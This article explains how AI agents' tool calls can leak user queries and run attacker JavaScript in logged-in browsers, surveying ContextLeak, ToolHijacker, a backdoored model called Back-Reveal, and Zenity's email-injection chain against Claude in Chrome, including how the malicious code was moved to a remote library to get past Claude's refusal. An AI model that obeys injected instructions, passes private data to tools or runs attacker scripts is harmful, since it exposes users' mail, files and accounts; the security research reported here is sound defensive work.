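# How AI agents' tool calls can leak a user's query and run an attacker's JavaScript in the browser

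## Agents, tool calls and the rule that keeps websites apart

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a page reader or a mail client. Agentic browsers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, put an agent inside a web browser or a browser extension, where it reads and acts on pages for the user.

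This arrangement creates two security problems. A tool call may send the user query, which is what the user typed to the agent, to a server the user never chose. Some tools also run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in the user's browser, where code supplied by an attacker can read and send whatever the page can. Both problems depend on what a tool call consists of and how browsers keep one website's scripts away from another's data.

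### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has an article open in an agentic browser and types "summarise this page". The model cannot open the page itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software then executes the call. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a schema for each tool (a name, a description, the arguments it takes) and later the result, but never the tool's code.

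The model's context is all the text available to it in a session: the query, the conversation so far, the tool list, the tool results and any memory from earlier sessions. The context grows with every round. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, describes sending the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output back to the model together before it writes its answer. For the summary request, with a tool that runs in the user's browser, the rounds look like this.

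| Step | What the context holds | Which machine sends what |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Tool list, any earlier conversation or memory, "summarise this page" | The browser sends all of it to the model provider's server |
| Tool call | The same, plus a call to a page-reading tool with the tab or address as its argument | The provider's server returns the call to the browser |
| Execution | No change yet | The browser requests the page from the article's site, or sends nothing if the tool reads the tab already open |
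| Tool result | The same, plus the text of the article | The browser sends the longer context to the provider's server |
| Answer | The same, plus the summary | The provider's server returns the summary to the browser |

The query first goes from the user's computer to the model provider, which the user picked. The article's site receives only a request for the page. Some tool calls, however, must include part of the query to be useful. In OpenAI's own example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model calls a weather tool with "Paris" as the location.

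Some tools run on the provider's servers. Anthropic runs its web search and web fetch tools this way, and the model may search, read and search again several times before anything comes back to the user's application. These requests do not carry the logins stored in the user's browser, which limits what they can fetch. They also do not cross the user's network, so a filter there cannot inspect them.

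### Scripts, logins and origins

A website's server sends JavaScript along with the page, and the user's browser runs it. According to *What is JavaScript?* in MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers, JavaScript is involved whenever a page does more than display static information. Scripts can read and change the page they run in and send requests over the network.

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, treats each request as independent of the last, so a site needs some way to recognise a returning user. *Cookies and Session Management*, a chapter from the textbook for CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley, describes the usual method. After a successful login, the server generates a random session token and sends it to the browser in a cookie, a small piece of stored data. The browser automatically attaches that cookie to later requests, and the server looks up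 the token to identify the user, who doesn't have to enter the password again. During the session, software that can make the browser visit the site will generally get the user's own version of the page.

Sites can limit this a little with two cookie attributes. According to MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, JavaScript cannot access a cookie with the HttpOnly attribute. The SameSite attribute controls whether the browser sends a cookie with requests that start on another site. Under the default setting, Lax, the browser still sends the cookie when the user follows a link to the site that set it. An agent that navigates to a page may well look like a user following a link.

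Browsers separate websites by origin. The internet standard *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Two articles on wikipedia.org share an origin if the browser loads both over https. Changing the scheme to http, the host to www.wikipedia.org, or the port gives a different origin. The browser's same-origin policy stops scripts of one origin from reading another origin's content. For example, if someone has Gmail open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the malicious site's scripts cannot read the mail (CS 161, *Same-Origin Policy*).

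The policy restricts reading much more than sending. Barth states that "sending information to another origin is permitted", within limits on format, and explains that a browser that blocked all such requests could not follow hyperlinks. The policy therefore does little to stop a script that already holds private data from sending it elsewhere.

A script runs with the authority of the page that loads it, whichever server the code came from. If a page on cs161.org includes a script from google.com, the script runs with the origin of cs161.org. According to Barth, a script can reach every resource in its origin, whereas an image carries no authority.

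Cross-site scripting (XSS) exploits this. The attacker gets JavaScript into a page on somebody else's site, and the visitor's browser runs it with that site's authority. CS 161's *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)* distinguishes two forms. In stored XSS, the site saves the attacker's code, in a social media post for example, and serves it to other users. In reflected XSS, the code is in a link and the site echoes it back into the page, as a carelessly written search engine might echo a search term. In both forms the same-origin policy works as designed, but it doesn't block the script because the script runs with the site's own origin. MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)* lists what the code can then do, including changing the page, reading the site's local storage and making requests with the user's credentials. HttpOnly prevents the script from reading the session cookie, but the browser still attaches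 the cookie to the script's requests.

### Prompt injection

In the summary example, the article's text ends up in the same context as the user's query. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from the user. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines a web page that tells the assistant to retrieve the user's private data and email it to an attacker. He thought there was "a very good chance" that a model asked to summarise the page would do so. The victim would be the user, who had typed nothing odd. Willison distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which the person typing to the model is the one attacking it.

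The cause is the way a model receives text. Willison describes everything in the context as glued together into one sequence of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The agent's software labels the pieces. Anthropic's format, for example, puts each tool result in its own block, although that block is inside a message with the user's role. The label can influence how the model treats the block, but no separate mechanism stops the model from acting on the block's contents.

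XSS involves a similar confusion of data and code, but web developers had an advantage in dealing with it because HTML has a fixed grammar. A site can replace the character that opens a tag with an encoded version, which the browser will display without treating it as code. CS 161 describes a standard set of such replacements as robust. Ordinary language has no such character to encode. Any sentence that reads like an instruction may work as one, and the possible phrasings are endless. Models also don't behave identically on every run, so a defence that worked once can fail on the next attempt.

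Models can still become much better at resisting injection, and they have. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios against versions of coding agents current in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, his running notes on the subject, wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted any version of the mode could stop. Even if all 720 attempts counted as independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is wider because the attempts were repeated tries at 72 scenarios, and attackers can devise others.

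### What theft requires

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. One tool can supply more than one of these. A mailbox, for example, contains private data, and anyone who knows the address can send text to it. Willison gives the example of a GitHub connector for agents that supplied all three. It could read private code repositories and public issues, which an attacker can write, and it could send stolen data out by creating pull requests (proposed code changes).

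This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing. Willison argues that removing one is the only reliable remedy, and that the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. When the data at risk is the user's query, the private-data condition is met from the start, because the query is always in the agent's context. A person who asks about a medical symptom or a planned lawsuit has given the agent private data without connecting any accounts.

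Trail of Bits, a security firm that had tested several agentic browsers, published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* in January 2026. The paper divides the agent's surroundings more finely, into four trust zones. The chat context is the part of the agent that runs on the user's side, including the conversation history. Third-party servers are mainly the model provider's, and Trail of Bits considers data sent there to be outside the user's control, even if the user sent it willingly. Browsing origins are the websites the user interacts with, each of which is a separate zone. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and documents. The paper identifies four flows between these zones.

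| Flow | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network to chat context | A tool loads an untrusted page or PDF |
| CTX_IN | Browsing origins to chat context, and on to the provider | A tool reads the user's data from a logged-in site |
| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context to browsing origins | A tool logs the user in or adds to the browsing history |
| CTX_OUT | Chat context to external network | A tool requests an address that contains chat text |

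INJECTION alone lets an attacker plant false information in the conversation. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker extract chat text, as Trail of Bits did in its tests, and adding CTX_IN as well lets the attacker extract data from sites where the user is logged in. These three flows correspond to Willison's conditions. REV_CTX_IN has no counterpart among them because it concerns what an attacker can write into the user's accounts and history. One Trail of Bits demonstration silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

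Summarising a page the user is logged in to involves INJECTION and CTX_IN even when nothing has gone wrong. A script-running tool takes JavaScript as its argument, and the browser executes that code in a web page. Such a tool can involve CTX_IN and the other two, because the code goes from the chat context into an origin, where it can read the origin's data and send it out.

The same-origin policy gives little protection here because it governs scripts in web pages, and the agent is not a page script. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that when an agent reads across origins, the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against injection. Trail of Bits wants to extend the policy to agents.

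### A query leaving, and an attacker's code running

People often run these two events together, and either can happen without the other.

A tool call can leak a user's query without running any of the attacker's code. If injected text causes the model to open a URL that contains part of the conversation, the request itself sends that data to the server, which only has to log it. A query can also leak without an attacker, when a model copies more of the user's words into a search than the search needs.

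Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in someone else's page, long predates agents and does not require one. The code can read the page and the site's stored data, but not the agent's context, which the agent's software and the provider's servers hold outside the page. The code can read the user's query only if the agent types the query into the page or passes it to the page's code as an argument.

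Running code gives the attacker more access than a leaked query does. The leak exposes what the user typed, plus anything else in the context that the model copied into the call. A script running with the authority of the user's webmail can open messages that were never in the model's context and send mail in the user's name.

Once the script is running, it also no longer depends on the model. A trained refusal or an approval prompt might stop the tool call that starts it, but the requests that follow come from the page with the user's cookies attached, so the site has little way to distinguish them from requests made by its own code.

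## How a user's query gets into the arguments of a tool call

A tool receives only the arguments that the model writes into the call, not the rest of the agent's context. If the model passes only "Paris" to a malicious weather tool, the attacker can learn only that somebody asked about Paris. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for theft through a malicious tool: the agent must choose the tool, the model must put the private text into the arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker.

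A tool that runs on the user's own computer with the agent's file permissions may be able to read saved memories or the list of installed tools from disk. But it normally gets the query the user has just typed only as an argument.

The attacker also needs to get a tool into the agent's tool list. Many agents take tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that other people have written, and anyone can install such tools from public directories. A web page can also register tools with a visiting agent, with no installation needed. Either way, the tool's description ends up in the agent's context, and all the success rates that Jia and colleagues report are for attacks where it is already there.

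### Getting the tool chosen

An agent with several suitable tools chooses among them largely by name and description, and the tool's author writes both. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that exploits this. The attacker picks a target task in advance and writes a tool description meant to make the agent choose that tool however the user phrases the task. On the MetaTool benchmark, an agent using GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool in 96.43% of attempts, although the researchers had prepared the description on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. ToolHijacker does not control what the agent then passes to the tool.

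ContextLeak also targets the arguments, but it has to work for queries the attacker cannot foresee. A language model writes candidate names and descriptions for the malicious tool, and reinforcement learning rewards it when a test agent chooses the tool and copies the agent's context into the call. Jia and colleagues trained on 800 simulated users and tested on 200 others, spread evenly over ten subject areas that included email, medicine and travel. Each had a query, three rounds of earlier conversation, and a list of three to five legitimate tools plus the malicious one.

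The selection rate is the share of these users for whom the agent chose the malicious tool. It was 0.92 (184 of 200 users) when the attacker wanted the query. A cruder attack, which took an ordinary description and added explicit commands to ignore the other tools, reached 0.14. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, the same small open-weight model that ContextLeak had trained against.

### Getting the query into the arguments

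In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), a hand-written tool description contained an instruction for the model to forward the whole conversation once the user typed a trigger phrase. A month later, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, obtained similar data by naming the parameters of a simple addition tool after the information they wanted, such as the conversation history, which the models then filled in. This worked on several models through their APIs and in the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps.

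The newer parts of ContextLeak are its automatic search and its measurement of how much text leaks. Jia and colleagues call it the first attack to use a tool's name and description to influence both which tool an agent selects and what arguments it passes. That is a little generous, since the handwritten Trail of Bits description already did something similar.

The measurement is an edit-distance score. Let C be the text the attacker wants, here the user's query, and let A be the text that arrives in the arguments. The score is

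1 − Lev(A,C) / max(|A|,|C|)

where |A| and |C| are lengths in tokens, and Lev(A,C), the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn A into C. Take the query "Can my landlord evict me while I am being treated for cancer", which has 12 words, and count each word as a token. If the argument leaves out "being", the distance is 1 and the longer text has 12 words, so the score is 1 − 1/12, or 0.92.

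The score weights every word equally, so leaving out "cancer" would also give 0.92, even though the most private word would not have leaked. Extra text lowers the score even when the entire query has leaked. For example, all 12 words followed by 12 words of padding score 0.5. The average also covers only the users for whom the agent chose the tool, so it can be high even when very few queries are stolen.

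The average score for queries was 0.99, which is close to a word-for-word match. Jia and colleagues then tried the attack, without retraining it, on agents running other models.

| Model behind the agent | Query: selection rate | Query: score | History: selection rate | History: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
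| GPT-5-mini | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The selection rate drops on unfamiliar models, but the score for queries hardly changes. Once one of these agents has picked the tool, it passes nearly the whole query to it. Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions better. The table supports this only weakly, since GPT-5.1 chose the tool less often than GPT-5-mini did. Changing the subject matter made less difference than changing the model. On simulated users from other subject areas or another dataset, the selection rate for queries was between 0.82 and 0.87.

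Much of a query can end up in the arguments even when the attacker has not optimised for it. Jia and colleagues ran ToolHijacker in the same test, and it scored 0.74 on queries although it is designed only to get a tool selected. Two other attacks originally designed for that purpose scored only about 0.2. On the conversation history, ContextLeak scored 0.85 and ToolHijacker 0.54, a larger gap than on queries.

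Jia and colleagues came closest to a field test, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer Claude models have since surpassed. They presented 100 attack cases, each with one malicious tool in a list of 20. The agent chose the malicious tool in 22 cases, with an average score of 0.77. Random choice would have selected it 5% of the time. The attacks targeted the agent's memory of earlier exchanges, so the 22% figure doesn't measure how often queries are stolen. It is also hard to say why this figure is so much lower than the others, because the model, the agent software and the length of the tool list all changed at once.

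A 22% leak rate is still serious for a tool that stays installed. If tasks were independent, the chance of at least one leak in ten tasks would be 92%. They are probably not independent, since a description that fails to persuade an agent once may well fail again.

Openly worded attacks work less well on commercial products. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven agent programs in November 2025. One malicious tool claimed priority over all other tools and asked for the user's prompt as an argument, which it then wrote to a log. The code editor Cursor complied without a warning, and the log kept recording the user's prompts and tool calls. Four programs blocked the tool. Claude Desktop and Langflow partly resisted the attack. Claude Desktop, for instance, did not run the tool automatically but would run it if the user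 asked.

### Sending the arguments on

This condition is easiest to meet when the tool is a service on its author's server, because the arguments arrive there as soon as the call executes. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes an operator whose tool does its job correctly but who keeps the data it receives. Nothing on the user's machine is malicious in that case, so a scan of it will find nothing.

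If the tool's code runs locally, a scanner can at least inspect it. *MalTool* (2026) covers general malware detection, such as VirusTotal, and scanners that Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group made for agent tools. According to Jia and colleagues, it showed that such scanners are not good enough, particularly against harmful behaviour that appears only when the tool runs.

ContextLeak used a harmless stub as the tool and counted an attack as successful when the user's query reached the arguments. It did not test whether the query then reached an attacker. A remote tool run by the attacker receives the query when the agent calls it, but a local tool's code must still send it over the network, where a filter may block the request.

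### Screening descriptions and hardening the model

Since the attack depends on the tool's description, one defence is to screen descriptions before anyone installs the tool. Jia and colleagues gave four detectors 200 ContextLeak tools and 200 legitimate ones. The detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools, while raising false alarms on at most 2% of the others. Three of them look for prompt injection in general. The fourth, Ant Group's MCPScan, is specific to MCP tools, and its description check missed every one. (Its other stages analyse code, and there was nothing in the stub for them to find.)

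The detectors look for suspicious instructions, and ContextLeak's descriptions contain none. They present the user's full request as necessary for the tool to work properly, as a legitimate tool's description might. Shi and colleagues also point out that an MCP server can change its description after the agent has approved it, so screening at installation would miss the change.

The other defence is to fine-tune the model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. Jia and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned this way, called StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. They also measured how well each version used tools when no malicious tool was present, with GPT-4o grading the arguments from 1 to 10.

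| Model | Chose the right tool (no attack) | Argument quality (no attack) | Chose the malicious tool (query as target) | Score for the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.18 | 3.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| StruQ | 0.15 | 2.83 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| SecAlign | 0.17 | 2.57 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

StruQ and SecAlign cut selection of the malicious tool by more than three quarters. The undefended model chose the right tool only 18% of the time, so it had little ability to lose, and the hardened versions lost between one and three percentage points. With 200 users, a three-point drop is six people, which is well within chance. These figures don't support Jia and colleagues' conclusion that the defenses worked mainly by weakening tool use, and so improved security by reducing utility.

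Meta-SecAlign's results contradict this explanation even more strongly. It chose the right tool exactly as often as SecAlign did, but the malicious tool succeeded against it four times as often, so choosing tools poorly can't be what protected SecAlign.

Argument quality gives the claim more support, because SecAlign's grade fell by about a point. But the grading scale reserves 1 to 3 for missing tools or incorrect arguments, and even the undefended model averaged only 3.55. Results from an agent this weak are little evidence of how much hardening would degrade a useful one. Qwen-3.5-9B, which chose the right tool 58% of the time, would have been a better model for measuring this.

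Shi and colleagues' ToolHijacker attack succeeded against StruQ in 99.71% of attempts, which is also a reason not to rely on StruQ's low figure. ToolHijacker targets one known task, so its malicious tool can appear to match that task closely, whereas a ContextLeak tool has to be selected for queries across a whole subject area. That difference may explain the gap in success rates. If it does, StruQ would offer little protection from an attacker who can guess what the user will ask.

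### A model trained to leak

ContextLeak uses a malicious tool with a model the attacker has not altered. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that uses a malicious model instead. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant for a group such as livestreamers or people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's. Users download it and connect it to their own tools.

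The fine-tuning plants a backdoor that responds to ordinary words from the field, such as the names of a streaming program and a streaming site in the same question. The model then calls the agent's memory tool, which returns stored details such as the user's name, email address and location. Next, it makes the web search the user would expect and adds a second call. The extra call sends a request to the attacker's server with the stored details encoded in the URL, and the user still gets a helpful answer.

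Zhang and Pei tested this on three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using invented personal data in a sandbox. In every configuration, the backdoor worked on more than 94% of the queries containing trigger words. On 5,000 general queries, triggers of two or more words activated it at most 0.3% of the time. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, fell by less than 1%, so someone trying out a model before using it would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

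The attacker's server can also return text that leads the model to ask the user for more details. The figures for these longer conversations are calculated upper bounds that assume the user keeps answering.

Neither of the defences that Jia and colleagues tested applies here. Screening tool descriptions finds nothing because none of them is malicious, and hardening a model against injected text does not help when the model has been trained to leak. Text in a fetched web page can also make an unmodified model send a similar request, but in that case there is text to detect. Zhang and Pei tested filters that examine retrieved content, and these did not stop the theft because they do not inspect the agent's outgoing requests.

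The attack works only if the user runs a model from an untrusted publisher and gives it both a memory and a tool that can contact any address. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that centrally hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed.

### Why argument checks let the query through

Both attacks have to put private text into a tool call, so an obvious defence is to inspect the arguments before the call goes out. This is difficult because tools often need the user's words. For example, a search engine needs the user's question, and a translation tool needs the whole text.

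Agents also send more than the tool needs when no attacker is involved. Li and Xu gave three older models 20 everyday requests, including one about the weather for a cardiology appointment in Cleveland. The weather service needed only the city, but the call also included the street address and mentioned cardiology. Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained unnecessary private data. Explicit instructions to minimise it lowered the range to 36–76%. Unnecessary query data in an argument is therefore common without an attack and a poor sign of one.

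Li and Xu's remedy is to rewrite the arguments, for example by replacing a street address with the name of the city. They tested 20 scenarios against mock services, and 16 gave equivalent results after rewriting. The other four were map requests that needed the address the software had removed. Searches about addiction, child custody or bankruptcy raise a similar problem, because the private fact is what the user wants to look up. These searches were among the five requests for which no privacy instruction stopped the models from over-sharing.

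*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) checks each value in a tool call separately, then sends it, removes it or asks the user about it. It sends a value without asking only if the value comes from a suitable source, the task calls for it and the receiving tool is an appropriate recipient. On 120 invented travel, shopping and healthcare tasks, this cut the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 0.84 to 0.09, and from 0.76 to 0.06 on a high-risk subset. Agents still completed 97% of the tasks, assuming the user approved every request.

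These are good results for careless agents, but the check has a weakness against malicious tools, at least for the query. The query has a suitable source because the user typed it for this task. ArguShield judges the other two points partly from the tool's schema and stated purpose, both of which the attacker wrote. Fu and Fu's tests include no tool with a false stated purpose, and Li and Xu put prompt injection outside their scope, so it is unknown how well either system would work against ContextLeak.

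A malicious tool is also hard to recognize from the form of its arguments, because many other tools have free-text fields that could hold a user's query. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's GPTs, in which 36.9% had at least one loosely constrained free-text field, with names like "query" or "notes".

Checks of this kind should better protect the conversation history and stored memories. ArguShield normally asks before it releases values from a user's profile or from earlier in the conversation, and a weather tool plainly doesn't need three rounds of old conversation. But encoding can defeat a check that looks for recognisable text. Back-Reveal encodes the stolen details, and blocking everything unreadable would cause many false alarms because, as Zhang and Pei note, legitimate software routinely encodes its parameters.

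Leaving the decision to the user also has limits. Of the seven programs that Huang and colleagues tested, only Cline displayed all of a tool's arguments prominently, while Cursor and Langflow hid or truncated them. If the malicious tool poses as a search engine, even a user who can see the whole argument will see only the question they just typed.

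## Tools that run JavaScript in the user's logged-in browser

Most of a browser agent's tools do one small job each, such as clicking a button or returning the text of a page, but a script-running tool runs whatever JavaScript is in its argument. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension (also known as Claude for Chrome), has the best-known tool of this kind. The extension has passed seven million downloads, according to the newsletter aicentral.

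### What the tool is for

A copy of the extension's tool list on Mintlify, a documentation host, includes the script-running tool and narrower tools that read a page's text, find an element, fill in a form field, click and scroll. The agent can therefore do most everyday tasks without running code.

Scripts help most with debugging. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes pairing the extension with Claude Code so that a developer can build a site, open it in the browser and have Claude read the error messages and the DOM (the browser's live record of the page). A script can inspect a value that never appears on screen, or change an element to see whether a fault goes away. Scripts can also save time on ordinary pages, because one call can collect every row of a long table or fill in twenty form fields, which might otherwise take dozens of clicks.

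According to a third-party analysis on GitHub Gist, the extension takes a screenshot after each batch of commands and sends it back to the model. Screenshots don't show network requests, and although the extension has another tool for reading those, something would have to prompt the model to call it. A script can therefore do its visible job while also making network requests that the model doesn't detect.

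The code runs with the page's origin and the user's login. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* compares this to "universal" cross-site scripting. Ordinary cross-site scripting needs a flaw in a particular site, whereas this tool works on any site the extension can open. The site's precautions against hostile text offer little protection because the extension puts the code directly into the page.

### Seven agentic browsers compared

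Tools that run scripts were unusual in early 2026. In late January and early February, Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested how seven agentic browsers treated the same-origin policy. They checked what each agent did in a page, whether its chat memory carried information from one site to another, and what it read: other tabs, hidden text, passwords, and frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, as many adverts are.

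The researchers' test pages described the animals that a fictional Alice liked, with a different animal in each frame or tab. If the frame mentioned horses, for example, and an agent brought up horses when asked about the outer page, it had read the frame. The researchers counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once. When an attempt failed, they repeated it at least three times in fresh chats.

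| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page at the user's request | Types what the page tells it to | Runs JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
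| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | No |

For the column on page instructions, the researchers told each agent to do whatever the page specified, so the results measure willingness to comply more than vulnerability to injection. All the products could see pages as the logged-in user saw them. Claude in Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

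Only Claude in Chrome ran JavaScript. At the researchers' request, it changed the background colour of a page, and then of a frame from another origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this the most dangerous capability an agent might have. They connect it with Anthropic's decision to build the product as an extension with permission to access every site, whereas the browser vendors built the other agents into their browsers. A "No" in the table means only that the agent didn't do something, because the researchers could not always tell whether the software lacked the ability or the model declined to use it.

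An agent can break the same-origin policy without running scripts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode, using an attacker's page that contained a frame from another site and a form. The page also contained instructions to include the frame's contents in the summary and type it into the form. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed them, and the form automatically submitted the text to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more realistic, because many sites refuse to load inside another site's page or load there without the user's login, while adverts routinely appear inside other sites' pages.

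The researchers used a simplified injection and their own test sites. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete injection attack. Anthropic had not replied when the researchers published.

Their Claude demonstration was even weaker evidence of an attack. A frame contained text instructing Claude to alter the surrounding page. Claude asked for confirmation, the researcher typed "Yes", and Claude used JavaScript to add a line to that page. The test showed that the tool can carry out a frame's instruction on a page that the frame's own scripts couldn't modify. But because there was no working injection and the user had agreed to the change, it didn't show that an attacker could trigger the tool. A month before these tests began, however, Zenity Labs had told Anthropic about an injection that did work.

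### From one email to the mailbox

Zenity, an AI security company, published the attack in August 2026 together with one on Atlas, SecurityWeek reported. The attacker sends the victim an email that looks like a friendly invitation to coffee but contains hidden instructions. The attack starts when the victim asks Claude to summarise their latest emails, even if they haven't opened this one.

Claude followed the instructions in the hidden text and called the tool that runs scripts. In Zenity's first version, the script only displayed a message box, which showed that an email could make code run.

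Claude at first refused to run scripts that read the page's contents or sent network requests, even when Zenity disguised the code. Zenity then moved the harmful code to its own server, so it no longer appeared in the tool call that Claude evaluated. The script in the tool call only loaded a code library from that server and used it for a routine programming task. The library did the task correctly and ran Zenity's code at the same time.

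The next safeguard should have been the user's approval of the websites Claude would use, which the extension asked for in the mode then called "Ask before acting". According to Zenity Labs, the script-running tool did not need this approval, so the attack worked in that mode as well as in "Act without asking".

The code ran in the victim's Gmail tab, where it collected the subjects, senders and full text of messages and sent them to Zenity's server. Gmail answered the requests because they came with the victim's session cookies. Zenity describes the target as the entire inbox, but its code worked from a list that covers only recent email. Claude then gave the victim the summary they had asked for.

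Plan approval failed to stop a second attack, on Google Drive. Before starting work, Claude showed the user a plan that accurately listed the sites it intended to visit. The plan didn't show that text injected through a stranger's email had made Claude add Drive to the list. The user approved what looked like a reasonable plan to read email and help with Drive. Zenity's code then shared every file in the Drive with the attacker's account, which would keep its access even if the user changed their password.

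Zenity also used its access to the mailbox to take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. Zenity doesn't mention any check on the request that fetched the outside code or on the one that sent the mail out.

The chain proves that the attack was possible, but its reliability is unclear because Zenity doesn't say how many attempts it made or which model it used. Zenity also sells protection against such attacks. Still, in its demonstration, text from an outsider started the script-running tool during an ordinary request, which the University of Washington study did not show.

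### Anthropic's response and what has changed

Zenity reported the injection on 27 December 2025 and the full chain on 12 January 2026, both through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. HackerOne closed the second report as a duplicate the next day. On 27 January the first report was closed as "Informative", a label for reports that do not lead to a fix, and Anthropic said the second was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in its August post that the vulnerabilities persisted.

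In *PleaseFix*, a conference talk on Zenity's findings, Bargury (2026) critically describes such features as "design choices, not vulnerabilities". This description may also explain why a bug-reporting programme didn't cover them. Anthropic couldn't have fixed the problem by correcting a line of code, because the tool was designed to run scripts on any site.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, also from August 2026, describes three improvements to the protections around the tool. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of injection attacks. Probes scan web content for likely injections and warn Claude about them. A classifier then compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match.

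Anthropic tested these protections with attacks written by professional red-teamers it hires to break its products. Without the probes or the classifier, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5. Probes alone reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only slightly, to 16.7%. With both protections in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic considers low-severity.

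This is a large improvement, and most of it seems to come from better models and the check on actions. The announcement doesn't mention the script-running tool, so the effect on Zenity's chain is less clear. The classifier has a good chance of stopping the attack, since loading a code library has nothing to do with summarising email. The attack would be harder to detect if the user had asked for help with debugging, where scripts and libraries are normal. And a classifier that sees only the tool call can't check the harmful code, just as Claude couldn't, because that code arrives later from another server.

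Anthropic also reorganised the approvals. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

- "Manually approve" replaces "Ask before acting". Claude asks before each action.
- "Automatically approve" leaves the decision to the safety check, which can block an action or pause to ask the user.
- "Skip all approvals" replaces "Act without asking". Nothing checks Claude's actions automatically.

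The newer version of the side panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, no longer has a plan to approve, so an attacker can't slip an extra site into one. The older panel keeps the plan. Automatic approval is the default in the newer panel, so a user who never changes the settings now depends mainly on the classifier. The guide also lists actions that Claude must never take in any mode, including "completing instructions from emails or web content". Zenity's email got Claude to do this, and the rule can work only when Claude recognises where an instruction came from.

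### Other browser agents

Claude in Chrome may no longer be the only tool that can run JavaScript in the user's logged-in browser. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a Chrome extension for Codex, its coding agent. According to aicentral, the extension has access to live browser state and DevTools, the browser's debugging tools. DevTools include a console that runs JavaScript in the open page, so the extension may be able to run scripts there too.

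Other products have different risks. According to Bargury's comparison, Atlas breaks the same-origin policy, Gemini and Edge reach services on the user's own computer, and Comet exposes the user's files. He considers the model's safety training the main protection in all of them.

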